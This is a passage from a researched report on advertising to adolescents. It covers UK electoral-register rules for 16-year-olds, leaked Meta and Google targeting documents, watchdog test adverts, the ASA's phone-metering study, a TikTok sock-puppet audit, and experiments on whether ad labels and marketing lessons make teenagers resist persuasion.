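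The Representation of the People Bill protects young people's registration data most strongly before the age of 16. UK Government's *Votes at 16* (2026) says that under-16s will not appear on any public version of the electoral register and cannot opt in to the open register, which anyone can buy. In Hansard's *Representation of the People Bill (Fourth sitting)* (2026), the official record of the Commons committee, the minister Samantha Dixon said that candidates could request a younger person's details, but only for an election in which that person will be old enough to vote, and without the date of birth. A 15-year-old who turns 16 before polling day could therefore receive campaign material. Other recipients of the data include the Electoral Commission and the intelligence agencies.

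Dixon did not distinguish between posting a leaflet to a 15-year-old and uploading her name and address to an advertising platform. Both might count as purposes relating to the election. If they do, it will be less safe to assume that voter lists in Britain mostly keep campaigns away from minors. The extra restrictions end at 16, and the government promises in its summary that safeguards will be in line with those for existing voters. Those safeguards suit someone entitled to hear from every candidate, but getting the vote does not make a 16-year-old better at recognising a tailored message.

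Peers have proposed amendments to the UK Parliament's *Representation of the People Bill* (2026) that would keep the voting age at 18 or start registration at 15. Another, from Baroness Taylor of Stevenage, would have registration officers in England start collecting data before the new registration age takes effect. Their annual household form would require the full name, date of birth and nationality of every 14- and 15-year-old at the address. An adult would usually fill it in, so teenagers might have no say in whether their details are handed over.

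None of these amendments would affect a party that buys time on a gaming channel. Britain prohibits political advertising on television and radio, and UK Parliament's *Lord Doyle's amendment, After Clause 73* would extend that ban to online video and audio services, regardless of the viewer's age or any use of personal data. The case for it resembles James McAteer's complaint in BBC's *Who's aiming for the Snapchat vote?*. He was watching wrestling on YouTube when a Conservative advert attacking the Labour leader came on. With a party political broadcast on television, he said, viewers know what it is and can choose whether to watch. As of late November, the Lords had not yet considered the amendment.

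## What documents, test adverts and audits show about marketers

Most of what outsiders know about how companies advertise to teenagers comes from leaks, lawsuits and researchers who posed as advertisers or as teenagers. In 2022 the British advertising regulator also metered the phones and tablets of 97 real children, recording which adverts arrived but not why. Leaked documents can show what a company knew or intended, but rarely what teenagers saw.

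### Internal documents

The Australian's *Facebook targets 'insecure' young people* (2017) described a 23-page Facebook document, marked "Confidential: Internal Only", on how the company could identify "moments when young people need a confidence boost" in users as young as 14. According to SiliconANGLE's *Report reveals Facebook document that could help advertisers target insecure kids* (2017), the document covered how Facebook could work out from posts, pictures and internet activity when young people felt stressed.

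Facebook admitted that the document existed but rejected the newspaper's interpretation. In *Comments on Research and Ad Targeting*, it said that it "does not offer tools to target people based on their emotional state". The company said that an Australian researcher had done the analysis, using anonymous and aggregated data, to help marketers understand how people express themselves, and that Facebook had never used it to target adverts. It conceded that the work had not gone through its usual review process for research.

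The newspaper and Facebook agree that Facebook had studied young people's moods and that an advertiser had received the results. Neither the newspaper's report nor Facebook's reply shows that anyone bought adverts on that basis. Facebook's denial covers only the tools that advertisers use to choose an audience. A delivery system that learns who clicks, and when, could still show teenagers more adverts when they feel low, even if no one offered "insecure" as a category. The memo cannot establish whether Facebook's system did this.

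The evidence of intent is stronger for a campaign that Google and Meta ran in 2024. Three years earlier, Google had promised to block advertising that targeted under-18s by age, gender or interests (Gurman, 2021, *Google limits ad targeting for users under 18*). In August 2024 the Financial Times, citing documents and people familiar with the campaign, reported that Google had worked with Meta to show adverts for Instagram to YouTube users aged 13 to 17. *Google and Meta accused of 'secret deal' to target teens with ads* (Lewis, 2024) reports that Spark Foundry US, an advertising agency, began the project on Meta's behalf in 2023. According to Business2Community, a pilot ran in Canada from February to April 2024 and a trial followed in the United States in May, with plans to extend the campaign to other countries and other Meta apps.

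The campaign targeted people whom Google's advertising system labels "unknown" because Google has not identified their age or other details. Google knew that this group contained a high concentration of under-18s, according to Marketing Beat's *Google and Meta caught red-handed in teen ad targeting sting* (2024).

A hypothetical example shows how targeting the "unknown" age group can substitute for targeting by age. A channel has 900 adult viewers and 100 teenage ones. If Google has worked out the age of nine in ten adults but only half the teenagers, the "unknown" group contains 90 adults and 50 teenagers. An advertiser who targets only this group raises the teenage share of the audience from 10% to 36% without selecting an age.

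Trade publications differed on whether this broke Google's rule or merely got round it. Business2Community quotes Google's response, "We prohibit ads being personalized to people under-18, period". Google also opened an internal investigation. Taken literally, the statement does not rule out the campaign, since an advert shown to everyone in the "unknown" group is not personalised to any of them. However, MediaPost's *Google, Meta Reportedly Struck Secret Ad Deal To Target Teens* notes that the documents suggested an effort to hide the campaign's true purpose. The people involved would have had little reason to hide it if they thought the rule plainly allowed the campaign.

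These accounts all depend on the Financial Times's reading of documents it saw, and they give no figure for how many teenagers the adverts reached. The campaign is still much better evidence than the 2017 memo of what the companies wanted, because it involved a named audience, an agency and adverts that ran.

### What the 2026 trials added

Lawsuits against Meta in 2026 brought out more internal documents. Those the legal press reported from a trial in New Mexico mostly concern how much young users are worth to Meta, and contain little about how advertisers reach them. *NM expert details Meta's zeal to 'acquire teens'* (Swift, 2026) reports that John Chandler, an expert witness for the state, showed the jury documents suggesting that Meta had targeted "tweens" aged 10 to 12 and young teenagers because of their higher "lifetime value" in advertising revenue. The company had put that value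 at about $270 for a 13-year-old. It had also created "personas" of users as young as 9, according to *Teens Worth $270 Each To Facebook, NM Jury Hears* (Salvatore, 2026).

In this testimony, "targeting" means trying to attract young users to the platform. Lifetime value normally counts all the revenue a company expects from a customer for as long as they stay, so much of the $270 could come from adverts the 13-year-old sees as an adult. An unsealed Instagram document also concerns attracting users. The Tech Oversight Project (2026), a campaign group, describes it as a plan to use teenagers to recruit their parents, younger siblings and grandparents. The $270 figure and the document both suggest that Meta had a commercial reason to attract users while they were young, whatever adverts it showed them.

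The verdicts weren't based on adverts either. OPB's *'Profits won.' The child safety trial against Meta kicks off* (2026) summarises two of them. In March a Los Angeles jury held Meta and Google responsible for the depression and anxiety of a young woman who had used social media compulsively as a small child, and awarded her $6 million. In New Mexico a judge ordered Meta to pay $567 million after a jury found that it had failed to protect young users from sexual exploitation.

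In August, Meta (2026) announced a settlement worth up to about $18 billion with 52 attorneys general from American states and territories, subject to court approval. The terms Meta lists include a two-hour daily limit, a block on its apps at night and new parental controls, but no limits on advertising. In the Center for Digital Democracy's *Meta Settlement Reaches the Features, Not the Engine* (2026), Kopp objected that the deal leaves Meta's advertising business unchanged.

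One term could still affect the adverts some teenagers get. Meta promised better technology for finding users aged 13 to 17 who have given an adult's date of birth. If it found an account like Dana's, its existing restrictions on advertising to minors should then apply to her. Kopp replies that Meta builds and runs the systems that decide who is a minor, and has a commercial interest in the result.

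### How much the platforms earn from minors

Platforms don't publish their yearly advertising revenue from minors, so Amanda Raffoul and colleagues estimated it in *Social media platforms generate billions of dollars in annual advertising revenue from U.S. youth* (2023). Their simulation of six large platforms combined survey and census data on the number of young American users on each platform, a parental-control company's records of minutes of use, and market researchers' estimates of advertising revenue. They estimated that the six platforms earned nearly $11 billion from advertising to American minors in 2022, including about $8.6 billion from users aged 13 to 17 and $2.1 billion from children aged 12 and under.

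Most of these inputs are estimates, and any model of this kind has to assume how much a teenager's attention is worth to advertisers compared with an adult's. Only the platforms could check that assumption. The total is probably right about the scale of the business, and the platforms are unlikely to treat billions of dollars as unimportant. But the total isn't evidence of targeting, since a company can earn a lot from teenagers by showing them all the same advert.

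### Test adverts

Researchers can also test which adverts a platform will accept by trying to place them. In April 2021 the campaign group Reset Australia reported that Facebook had approved the group's adverts for alcohol, gambling and other risky behaviour, aimed at Australians aged 13 to 17. The Tech Transparency Project, an American watchdog, then used the same method.

The Tech Transparency Project's *Pills, Cocktails, and Anorexia* describes six adverts that the group submitted to Facebook for American users aged 13 to 17. The adverts promoted pill abuse, alcohol, anorexia, smoking, dating and gambling, and Facebook approved all of them within hours. The group narrowed the audience using interest tags that Facebook derived from teenagers' behaviour. It aimed the pill advert at about 340,000 teenagers tagged with interests such as "pharmaceutical industry". Campaign for Accountability,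 which runs the project, reports in *TTP Investigation* (2021) that the tag for alcoholic drinks offered a potential audience of more than 900,000.

The researchers cancelled every advert before it could run, so the experiment tested Facebook's review process but did not measure teenagers' exposure. Facebook might also have caught some of the adverts later, because it can review an advert again after it goes live.

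Six approvals out of six is still informative, because if Facebook's review had approved only 60% of adverts like these, and each decision had been independent, the chance of all six being approved would have been under 5%. But the group chose the six adverts itself, and nobody outside Facebook knows how many similar ones the company was rejecting. The total number of harmful adverts approved also depends on how many advertisers submit, so even a low approval rate could let many through.

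In July 2021 Facebook announced in *Giving Young People a Safer, More Private Experience on Instagram* that within weeks advertisers could target under-18s only by age, gender and location, and no longer by their interests or their activity on other apps and websites. Users could already opt out of interest-based adverts, but Facebook agreed with youth advocates that young people might not be "well equipped to make these decisions". In doing so, a company that had relied on opt-outs accepted that a teenager's failure to object is a poor sign of consent.

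The Tech Transparency Project submitted the same six adverts again in mid-September. Facebook approved them all, most in less than an hour, according to the group's report *Facebook's Repeat Fail on Harmful Teen Ads*. Without interest categories, the group could target only 13- to 17-year-olds as a whole, a potential audience of up to 9.1 million. The pill advert's potential teenage audience was about 27 times as large as in May.

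Facebook's change made it harder for advertisers to single out vulnerable teenagers, even though the number an advert could reach had grown. In May, a real seller of pills could have targeted the 340,000 teenagers most likely to respond. After the change, it would have had to pay to reach millions who had no interest in pills. Facebook had still not fixed its review of adverts.

The group also noticed that Facebook's advertising tool still showed how many teenagers fell into categories such as "online gambling", although advertisers could no longer select them. This suggests that Facebook was still sorting teenagers by interest. According to research reported by The Independent, Facebook's automated delivery system also continued to use data on teenagers' online behaviour. In a letter to Mark Zuckerberg, Senator Markey's office (2021) asked him to explain the apparent inconsistency with the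 company's promises.

Meta has since removed gender as a targeting option as well. In its family guide, it also promises to use no information about teenagers except their age and location when showing them adverts. This appears to cover delivery as well as targeting. A researcher who cancels an advert before it runs cannot test this promise, because delivery hasn't started.

A third test, in January 2024, again examined how adverts are reviewed, this time with pictures the group made using Meta's own AI image generator. Tech Transparency Project's *Meta Approves Harmful Teen Ads with Images from its Own AI Tool* reports that Facebook approved the adverts, for ages 13 to 17, in under five minutes. The group wrote that it met no resistance, but its own account includes two initial rejections. Facebook approved an alcohol advert after the researchers changed one word, and an eating-disorder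 advert after they replaced one picture of a thin woman with another. The next day, it approved the alcohol advert with its original wording. Facebook's software could evidently detect both subjects, but did so inconsistently.

### What reached children's phones

For *The 100 Children Report* (2022), the British regulator, the Advertising Standards Authority (ASA), had the research company Kantar put metering software on the Android devices of 97 children aged 11 to 17. The software recorded the adverts they received on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, YouTube and ordinary websites for about a week per child, in March and April 2022.

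The software counted 11,424 adverts, including repeats. Of these, 435 (3.8%) were for products whose advertising Britain restricts by age. Gambling accounted for 269, alcohol for 86, food high in fat, salt or sugar for 74, and cosmetic procedures or weight loss for 6. Almost half the children (46) received at least one of these 435 adverts.

Many of these adverts probably complied with the rules. The British advertising code lets companies place age-restricted adverts where at least 75% of the audience is adult, so some children will see them. The ASA was most concerned about 73 adverts that reached ten children, either through accounts that gave a child's age or on sites likely to have a large young audience. A further 143 appeared on websites and apps with mostly adult audiences, where the ages on the children's social media accounts were irrelevant.

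On the four social media platforms, the regulator could compare the adverts with the age that each child reported having on the account:

| Age on the account | Accounts | Accounts that received an age-restricted advert | Age-restricted adverts received |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 17 or under | 93 | 9 (10%) | 72 |
| 18 or over | 35 | 10 (29%) | 118 |
| No date of birth reported | 80 | 15 (19%) | 62 |

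The ASA concluded that accounts with a false adult age received almost two-thirds more age-restricted adverts than accounts with a child's age (118 against 72). Those totals understate the difference because far fewer accounts had a false adult age. These accounts received an average of 3.4 such adverts each, more than four times the average of 0.8 for accounts with a child's age.

The 118 adverts went to only eight children, so one heavy user could shift that ratio considerably. Children who claim to be adults may also differ in other ways, such as being keener on betting or following more adult accounts. However, an earlier ASA study found a similar pattern. In 2013, the ASA monitored 24 children aged 11 to 15, ten of whom had registered as adults. All ten received at least one age-restricted advert on their own accounts, while none of the children who had given their real birthday did.

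Dana's false birth year is therefore a fairly common problem. In a separate survey of 1,000 British children for the same report, respondents said they had registered at least 11% of their accounts as belonging to someone over 18. The true share is probably higher, because the 11- and 12-year-olds said 35% of their accounts used their real birthday, which cannot be right on platforms with a minimum age of 13. Kantar gave the 97 children step-by-step instructions for finding their registered birthdays, but nobody checked the answers.

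The ASA may have underestimated exposure because Kantar dropped 18 panel participants whose browsing looked like an adult's. This was a sensible precaution against parents using the phone, but it could also have excluded 17-year-olds who visit betting sites, the teenagers likely to receive gambling adverts.

The software also could not record adverts on TikTok or Snapchat. The children spent about 23 minutes a day on TikTok, nearly a third of their time on the main platforms. The ASA points out that TikTok's British policies ban adverts for alcohol and gambling, so the gap may matter little for those products, but it matters more for marketing in general. On the platforms it covered, the software recorded video adverts and sponsored posts, so it would probably have missed an influencer praising a drink in an ordinary video.

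### Artificial accounts on TikTok

Solarova and colleagues looked for that kind of video on TikTok using a sock-puppet audit, in which researchers run artificial accounts and record what the platform shows them. They separated paid adverts, which companies buy from TikTok, from creator promotion. In creator promotion, a post promotes a product without any payment to TikTok, although a brand may have paid the creator. The European Union bars platforms from showing minors adverts based on profiling, but its legal definition of an advert leaves out creator promotion.

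The accounts in each pair had the same gender and interest, but one had a stated age of 16 or 17 and the other 20 or 21. Three pairs produced usable data, one each for beauty, fitness and gaming. All of them connected through Germany in December 2025. Each account spent a day searching for and liking videos on its subject. It then used TikTok's main feed for an hour a day over ten days, watching and liking videos that matched its interest and skipping the rest. Paired accounts ran at the same time so that the adverts they saw came from the same days.

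TikTok showed the six accounts 7,095 videos in total, and the researchers' software classified 1,346 of them as commercial. Paid adverts made up about 11% of the videos shown to the adult accounts, but only about 1% of those shown to the minor accounts. Creator promotion differed much less, at 12% for the adults and 10% for the minors. In the beauty pair, it was 22% for the adult account and 23% for the minor one. TikTok's age protections thus seem to have removed most of the paid adverts but much less of the creator promotion.

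The researchers then measured how closely the commercial videos matched each account's interest. TikTok showed the 16-year-old beauty account 148 items of creator promotion, of which 136 (91.9%) were about beauty. Some of these would have appeared anyway, because TikTok carries a lot of beauty promotion, so the researchers compared this share with the share for the two other minors' accounts, which had shown no interest in beauty. TikTok showed those two accounts 89 items of creator promotion in total, of which 5 (5.6%) were about beauty. The researchers call the difference of 86.3 percentage points the profiling effect.

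| Interest | Paid adverts, minor | Paid adverts, adult | Creator promotion, minor | Creator promotion, adult |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Beauty | −24 points | 16 points | 86 points | 60 points |
| Fitness | Received none | 10 points | 84 points | 67 points |
| Gaming | 33 points | 14 points | 93 points | 87 points |

The minors' paid adverts show no consistent pattern. The beauty account received fewer beauty adverts than expected from its baseline. Three of the gaming account's seven paid adverts were about gaming, which is statistically significant on the researchers' test, but seven adverts are far too few to support a conclusion. But creator promotion matched the minors' interests closely in all three cases.

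The paper's claim that the profiling of minors was "5-8 times stronger than for adult formal advertising" compares creator promotion shown to minors with paid adverts shown to adults, so it mixes differences in age and channel. Within creator promotion, the effect was 84 to 93 points for minors and 60 to 87 for adults, or 1.1 to 1.4 times as strong for minors.

The minor's effect is larger partly because the adult beauty account also saw a lot of fitness promotion, which raised the baseline for adults. Fitness made up 92% of the creator promotion that the adult fitness account saw, against 89% for the minor, so the adult's match was slightly closer. The audit gives little reason to think that TikTok tailors promotion more closely to minors than to adults.

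The accounts watched and liked every video on their subject, so their feeds would have filled up with beauty or gaming even if no one was selling anything. Because the published results don't break down the non-commercial videos by topic, it is unclear whether promotion followed the accounts' interests any more closely than ordinary posts did. TikTok may just have been recommending beauty videos, some of which were promotional, to someone who liked them. The result for a teenager is much the same either way, but a rule against deliberate targeting might not prevent it.

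Only 14 of the 237 items shown to the minor accounts had a TikTok tag marking them as paid partnerships or promotional content. The researchers' software classified the other 223 as undisclosed advertising, based on three frames from each video. When two of the researchers checked 113 videos by hand, each agreed with the software about the type of advert in roughly nine out of ten cases.

That check confirms that the software's classifications matched people's, but neither the software nor the people could tell whether anyone had been paid. The software's instructions treated visible product names and prices as signs of advertising, so it might count a video of a girl showing off a shampoo she had bought herself. Some of the unlabelled promotion was certainly commercial. Before the audit, the team examined about 50 videos by 15 influencers and found posts with promotional codes or advertising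 hashtags but no TikTok label. The exact share is less certain than the figure of 223 suggests.

The sample is also very small. Each figure for minors comes from one account with one interest, and the researchers did not run duplicate accounts of the same age to measure how much two feeds differ by chance. They dropped a fourth pair of accounts, interested in politics, partly because its feeds had narrowed to odd subjects such as AI-generated satire. The accounts were also new, whereas a real teenager may have shown TikTok several interests, such as swimming, cooking and make-up, over years of use.

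## What experiments show about adolescents and targeted adverts

An audit can use a test account to show that TikTok fills a 16-year-old's feed with beauty videos, but it can't measure whether those videos make a real teenager want shampoo. To measure the effects of adverts, researchers randomly divide teenagers into groups, show each group something different, and compare what the groups then think, intend or buy. Random assignment addresses a problem with the recruiters' figures, which is that people who responded to an advert may already have been interested.

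Most of these experiments test the same theory of how people defend themselves against persuasion. They mainly use adverts for food, e-cigarettes and other consumer products. None of the experiments described here uses an advert from an army, a college or a political party.

### The defence the theory predicts

The marketing scholars Marian Friestad and Peter Wright proposed in their 1994 persuasion knowledge model that people learn about persuasion over time and draw on that knowledge when they recognise an attempt to persuade them. Recognising the attempt changes what the message means to them. For example, a vlogger's praise for fish fingers sounds like a friend's tip until the viewer realises that the brand paid for it.

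This suggests a three-step defence for a teenager like Dana. She notices that a message is an advert, understands what the advertiser wants, and resists. Researchers usually split the second step into understanding the selling intent (the advertiser wants people to buy something) and understanding the persuasive intent (the advertiser is trying to get them to buy it by changing what they think and feel).

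The third step matters most for policy, because labels and lessons about advertising directly help only with the first two. Friestad and Wright, who wrote about people in general rather than children, did not assume that coping with persuasion always means refusing. Someone can see through an advert and still buy the product because she needs it. The experiments generally measure resistance as lower desire for the product, so they can't easily distinguish that person from someone whose defences failed.

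### Noticing an advert and understanding it

Packer, Croker and colleagues (2022), in *Advertising and Young People's Critical Reasoning Abilities*, reviewed 39 experiments with participants aged 4 to 18. Many children knew that an advert was selling something, but far fewer understood its persuasive intent. Only 40% of Australian 11- and 12-year-olds understood the intent of a McDonald's television advert. In a Belgian experiment, 12% of 10- to 12-year-olds understood the intent of a games-console advert inside a film clip.

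Eight of the studies that compared age groups found that understanding rose with age, and four found no significant difference. In another, Dutch pupils aged 12 to 14 were more likely than those aged 15 and 16 to recognise that an unlabelled YouTube video was advertising Fanta. Most of the comparisons involved children under 12, so there is little evidence on how understanding develops during the teenage years.

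Labels help older teenagers notice adverts. Lin, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of social media sponsorship disclosure on adolescents' advertising literacy*, tested this with 3,149 Taiwanese pupils aged 15 to 18. The pupils saw a social media post in which friends at a birthday gathering shared an alcohol-free Heineken. One group's version had no label, another's ended with advertising hashtags, and a third's had the hashtags and an opening sentence saying that Heineken had sponsored the post. Without a label, 65% recognised the post as an advert, compared with 69% with hashtags alone and 80% with both.

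The hashtags alone had very little effect, and even when the first sentence named the sponsor, one pupil in five did not think the post was an advert. These pupils were reading a questionnaire in class, and a teenager scrolling through a feed probably pays less attention. Much of the promotion found in the TikTok audit also had no label.

In a smaller experiment, reported in *Disclosing Influencer Marketing on YouTube to Children*, Boerman and van Reijmersdal (2020) showed 112 Dutch children aged 8 to 12 a three-and-a-half-minute video in which the YouTuber Enzo Knol cooks branded fish fingers. For about half of the children, the video began with ten seconds of large white text on a black screen, stating that the brand was paying him to advertise. Only 48% of the children who saw this text could later say what it was about.

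| | No label shown (50 children) | Label shown but not recalled (30) | Label shown and recalled (28) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recognised the advertising (1–6) | 3.6 | 4.1 | 5.1 |
| Understood the selling intent (1–6) | 2.7 | 2.9 | 3.9 |
| Remembered the brand | 56% | 67% | 93% |
| Liked the brand (1–6) | 4.5 | 4.3 | 4.5 |
| Wanted the fish fingers for dinner (1–6) | 3.5 | 3.2 | 3.4 |

The researchers concluded that a label works if children notice and remember it. The last column of the table may exaggerate the benefit, because children were not randomly assigned to remember the label. Those who remembered it are probably attentive children who would also have noticed the brand without it. Combining the two groups who saw the label restores the random comparison, and recognition is then about 4.6, compared with 3.6 without a label. The label therefore helped, but by less than the table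 suggests.

### From understanding to resistance

The last two rows of the table are less encouraging. Children who recalled the label understood much more about the video, but they liked the brand as much as children who had seen no label, and wanted the fish fingers almost as much. The label also made the brand easier to remember, which is what an advertiser would want. But the experiment included so few children that it could have missed a fairly large drop in desire for the fish fingers.

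Lin and colleagues' experiment was large enough to support the same conclusion more firmly. On a scale from 1 to 4, where 2 meant "probably not", the average intention to buy or try the drink was 1.96 without a label and 1.99 with the full disclosure. With over 1,000 pupils in each group, the disclosure is unlikely to have reduced average intention by more than a few hundredths of a point. But every group saw a post, so it is not clear whether the post had any persuasive effect for the label to reduce.

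Lin and colleagues still suggest that recognising an advert may protect teenagers, because pupils who recognised this one were less inclined to buy than others who understood it equally well. But recognition wasn't randomly assigned, and pupils who recognised the advert also tended to understand it better, which was linked to being more inclined to buy. Overall, the paper's estimates imply that pupils who recognised the advert were slightly more interested in the drink than those who didn't. The wording of the questions may partly explain this. One measure of understanding was whether pupils agreed that the brand was trying to influence them by appearing "in a context that I like", and pupils who liked the scene might readily agree.

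Packer and colleagues found a similar gap between understanding and resistance in the wider literature. They pooled nine experiments that compared children who saw an advert with children who saw none or an unrelated one. On average, seeing the advert improved attitudes to the brand or product by 0.40 standard deviations. If attitudes follow a bell curve, the average child who saw the advert liked the product more than about 65% of those who did not. This small-to-moderate effect came from a brief exposure and was about the same for digital and other adverts. The results varied far more between experiments than chance would explain, so the average does not reliably predict the effect of a particular advert.

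Seven studies in the review tested whether children who understood an advert were less affected by it, and five found no sign that they were. Packer and colleagues' conclusion that understanding is not protective is probably too strong. In the only one of the seven that they rated at low risk of bias, Dutch pupils aged 13 to 18 played a pizza-making game with or without a brand's name on it. Neither playing the branded version nor recognising its commercial purpose made a difference to how much players liked the brand, so the study can't show whether recognition protects against an advert that does persuade. The review also includes a Belgian experiment with 125 pupils aged 11 to 14, in which those with persuasion knowledge ended up liking an ice-lolly brand less than those without it.

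The results may be mixed because children need enough self-restraint to use what they know about advertising. Hoek (2020) found that prompting children's knowledge of advertising increased their implicit desire for the product, as measured by their automatic reactions. In children with good impulse control, the prompt reduced this desire. Neither the prompt nor self-restraint changed how much the children said they wanted the product.

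Another explanation is that children like the person doing the persuading. Boerman and van Reijmersdal asked the children how close they felt to Enzo Knol, for instance whether they wanted to be like him. Children who understood from the label that the video was selling something thought less of the brand, unless they felt very close to him. Around 60% of the children never or almost never watched his videos, so the finding about devoted fans rests on few children. If it holds, labels work least well on an influencer's devoted fans, who are also the viewers the influencer can most easily persuade.

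### Adverts matched to the person

In the experiments above, everyone in each group saw the same advert. Testing targeting also requires comparing an advert matched to the individual with one that isn't.

*Processes and effects of targeted online advertising among children*, published in 2017, reports an experiment with 231 children aged 9 to 13. The researchers varied whether an advert's product and colours fitted the child's social media profile. Matching the product made children think better of the brand and feel more inclined to buy, because they liked the advert more. Neither finding the advert personally relevant nor noticing the targeting explained the effect.

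This is roughly as expected, since a child who loves horses will enjoy an advert with horses in it even if it reaches her by accident. The experiment therefore measures the effect of matching an advert to a child's interests, not of surveillance itself. Advertisers buy the data to make that match. Dana could therefore find the swimming pictures in an advert appealing without wondering how the company knew that she swims.

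Two other experiments with children of the same ages had partly conflicting results. Desimpelaere, Hudders and Van de Sompel (2024), in *Children's Hobbies as Persuasive Strategies*, found that personalised adverts reduced liking for the brand but increased intention to buy among 166 children. Daems, De Keyzer and colleagues (2019), in *Personalized and cued advertising aimed at children*, tested 167 Belgian children and found that personalisation did not make them like a Facebook advert more. When the advert also carried a cue identifying it as advertising, the children were more aware that it was meant to sell something, but no less willing to recommend the product to others.

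Experiments of this size can reliably detect only differences of about 0.4 standard deviations or more, which is as large as the average effect Packer and colleagues reported for seeing an advert at all. Personalising an advert probably adds less than that, so some disagreement between the three experiments is unsurprising. Personalisation raised intention to buy in both of the experiments that measured it.

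Retargeting seems to have a similar effect on older teenagers. In an experiment with 363 adolescents aged 16 to 18, retargeted Facebook adverts produced stronger intentions to buy than non-retargeted ones. When the researchers added a text explaining the technique, the adolescents became more sceptical of it and less inclined to buy. Those who worried a lot about privacy were sceptical and less inclined to buy even without the explanation.

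Here the three-step defence worked roughly as the model predicts. The participants were older than in the other tests of personalised adverts, which may have helped. They also learned from the explanation that a company had followed them from one site to another, which many people find objectionable, whereas an "Ad" label gives people no reason to be annoyed.

Teenagers may also be less wary of adverts when they feel in control of their data. Brahim Zarouali, a communication researcher at the University of Antwerp, found that adolescents who felt they had more control over their privacy judged a targeted advert to be more convincing and reliable. A privacy menu might therefore make targeted adverts more persuasive, even to teenagers who never change a setting.

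All these experiments measured attitudes or intentions, and none recorded what participants later bought. A child can tick "probably yes" without having to buy anything. The matching was also crude compared with the automated testing of many versions that platforms offer. The results are consistent with targeting making adverts somewhat more persuasive, but they can't be used to estimate usefully how much a real campaign gains from it.

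### Whether older teenagers are harder to persuade

In 2006 the British researchers Sonia Livingstone and Ellen Helsper reviewed studies of food advertising and found no clear evidence that it affects older children less than younger ones, even though older children understand more. They suggested that adverts persuade people of different ages in different ways. A young child might respond to a cartoon character, whereas a teenager might be convinced by an argument about the product. On this view, greater understanding helps a person resist some forms of persuasion but makes them open to others.

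Later experiments have not settled the matter. Packer and colleagues found that advertising improved attitudes in both children up to 12 and teenagers, but they had too few suitable studies to say whether the effect differed between the two groups.

Some studies in their review seem to show that older pupils resist advertising. In Chile, researchers showed pupils aged 9, 12 and 15 a film clip containing McDonald's products. The older pupils were better at recognising the advertising and had a weaker preference for the brand. But every pupil in that comparison saw the products, so the weaker preference may simply reflect 15-year-olds liking McDonald's less than 9-year-olds do. An earlier Chilean experiment by the same researchers included pupils who saw the film without advertising. It found no significant differences in attitude to the brand by age or by whether pupils had seen the advertising.

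The best evidence that adverts influence older adolescents less comes from a much larger experiment in an online game for girls. *The effects of interactive brand placements in online games* (Van Reijmersdal, Jansz and colleagues, 2010) studied 2,453 players aged 10 to 17, some of whom encountered a Dutch bank's brand in the game. Among girls who had never used the brand, the placement influenced the intentions of the youngest more than those of the oldest. The researchers compared exposed and unexposed players at each age, which makes a general difference in taste between ages a less likely explanation, but the result concerns only one unfamiliar brand in one game.

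Packer and colleagues argue from their review that teenagers should not get weaker protection than younger children. This seems reasonable, because nobody has found an age at which adverts stop working. These experiments barely address whether teenagers need more protection than adults. *Processes and effects of targeted online advertising among children* concludes that children, "unlike adults", do not process targeting critically, but its 231 participants were all aged 13 or under. To find out, researchers would need to show the same adverts to teenagers and adults in the same experiment.

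Adults may not be good at resisting targeted adverts either. *Effects of online behaviorally targeted native advertising on persuasion*, by van Reijmersdal, Boerman and van Noort, examined adverts that blend in with the content around them. When the researchers targeted these adverts using people's online behaviour, participants recognised the tactic but were no less persuaded.

### The Texas cafeteria experiment

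The clearest case of teenagers learning to resist marketing comes from a middle school in Texas. Christopher Bryan, David Yeager and Cintia Hinojosa thought health lessons fail because they ask teenagers to give up something tasty now for a benefit decades away. They appealed instead to two things many teenagers already care about, fairness and freedom from adult control.

*New study finds simple way to inoculate teens against junk food marketing*, from Chicago Booth, the business school where Bryan worked, describes how the idea developed. In a first study in 2016, some pupils read an exposé of food companies that hook people on junk food and aim deceptive adverts at young children and the poor, while others read ordinary health education material. The next day, those who had read the exposé chose fewer junk snacks and were more likely to pick water over sugary drinks.

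The main experiment, published in 2019, involved 362 new pupils in the eighth grade, aged about 13 to 15. One group read the exposé and then did an exercise called "Make It True", using an iPad to write or draw on food adverts to make them honest. The Counter's *Teen rebels reject junk food* describes how one pupil wrote "He's doing it for money" on a picture of the rapper Drake promoting Sprite. The other group again had traditional health lessons.

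The school then gave the researchers a record of everything each pupil bought in the cafeteria that year, so they didn't have to rely on what teenagers said they ate. Over the remaining three months of school, boys who had done the marketing lesson bought 31% fewer unhealthy snacks and drinks per day than boys in the other group. Their purchases were 35% healthier overall, according to the Institute for Optimum Nutrition (2019). Both boys and girls also had less positive gut reactions to junk food marketing after the lesson, and this effect lasted too.

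Girls' purchases, however, were similar in the two groups. Science News Explores' *Youthful rebellion leads some teens to eat better* reports that girls in both bought slightly fewer unhealthy foods. The researchers suspected that the health lessons had worked on girls by mentioning calories, which could trigger social pressure to be thin. Because every group had a lesson, they could not tell whether both lessons had worked on girls or neither had. The girls' results are also a reason for caution about the rest of this literature, because one group's feelings about junk food marketing changed more than the other's without a matching difference in what they bought.

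The boys' result is impressive for such a short lesson, but it comes from one school and covers only what they bought there. A boy who skipped the cookies at lunch could have bought some on the way home.

An attempt in Spain to repeat the original result was less successful. *Effects of a Values Alignment Intervention on the Improvement of Eating Habits* (2025) describes a trial with 592 adolescents aged 12 to 16 in three schools. Pupils who had the marketing lesson reported eating more fruit and vegetables a week later, though the gain had shrunk somewhat by three months. They did not report eating less unhealthy food. The researchers had cut the lesson from 100 minutes over two sessions to 50 minutes in one, and they relied on pupils' own estimates of their daily snacks and sugary drinks. Either change could explain the weaker result, as could chance in the original experiment.

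The two trials still suggest, particularly alongside Desimpelaere and colleagues' experiment, that knowing about a tactic helps mainly when a teenager has some motive to use that knowledge. Desimpelaere's team trained some of the children in their study to recognise personalised adverts, and the training worked. But children who recognised the targeting then liked the brand more and were more inclined to buy, perhaps because they saw the match as a service. Bryan's team also taught pupils how marketing works, but gave them a reason to resent it. The need for a motive would also explain why the text about retargeting worked better than most labels.

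Education is therefore a plausible remedy for a particular kind of marketing, but it would be hard to extend to everything a teenager sees. Bryan's lesson concerned a single industry with a well-documented record of misleading adverts. There is no equally simple exposé of colleges or political parties, and a lesson that made pupils distrust all of them would do harm, because many British teenagers already ignore what politicians say.

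Education also can't remove the other reasons for buying, so a pupil who is annoyed with a crisp company can still want its crisps. When the Spanish researchers asked pupils why they ate unhealthy food and why it was hard to stop, the main answers were the taste, their friends and the food's addictive qualities.

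## What developmental research says about adolescents' judgement

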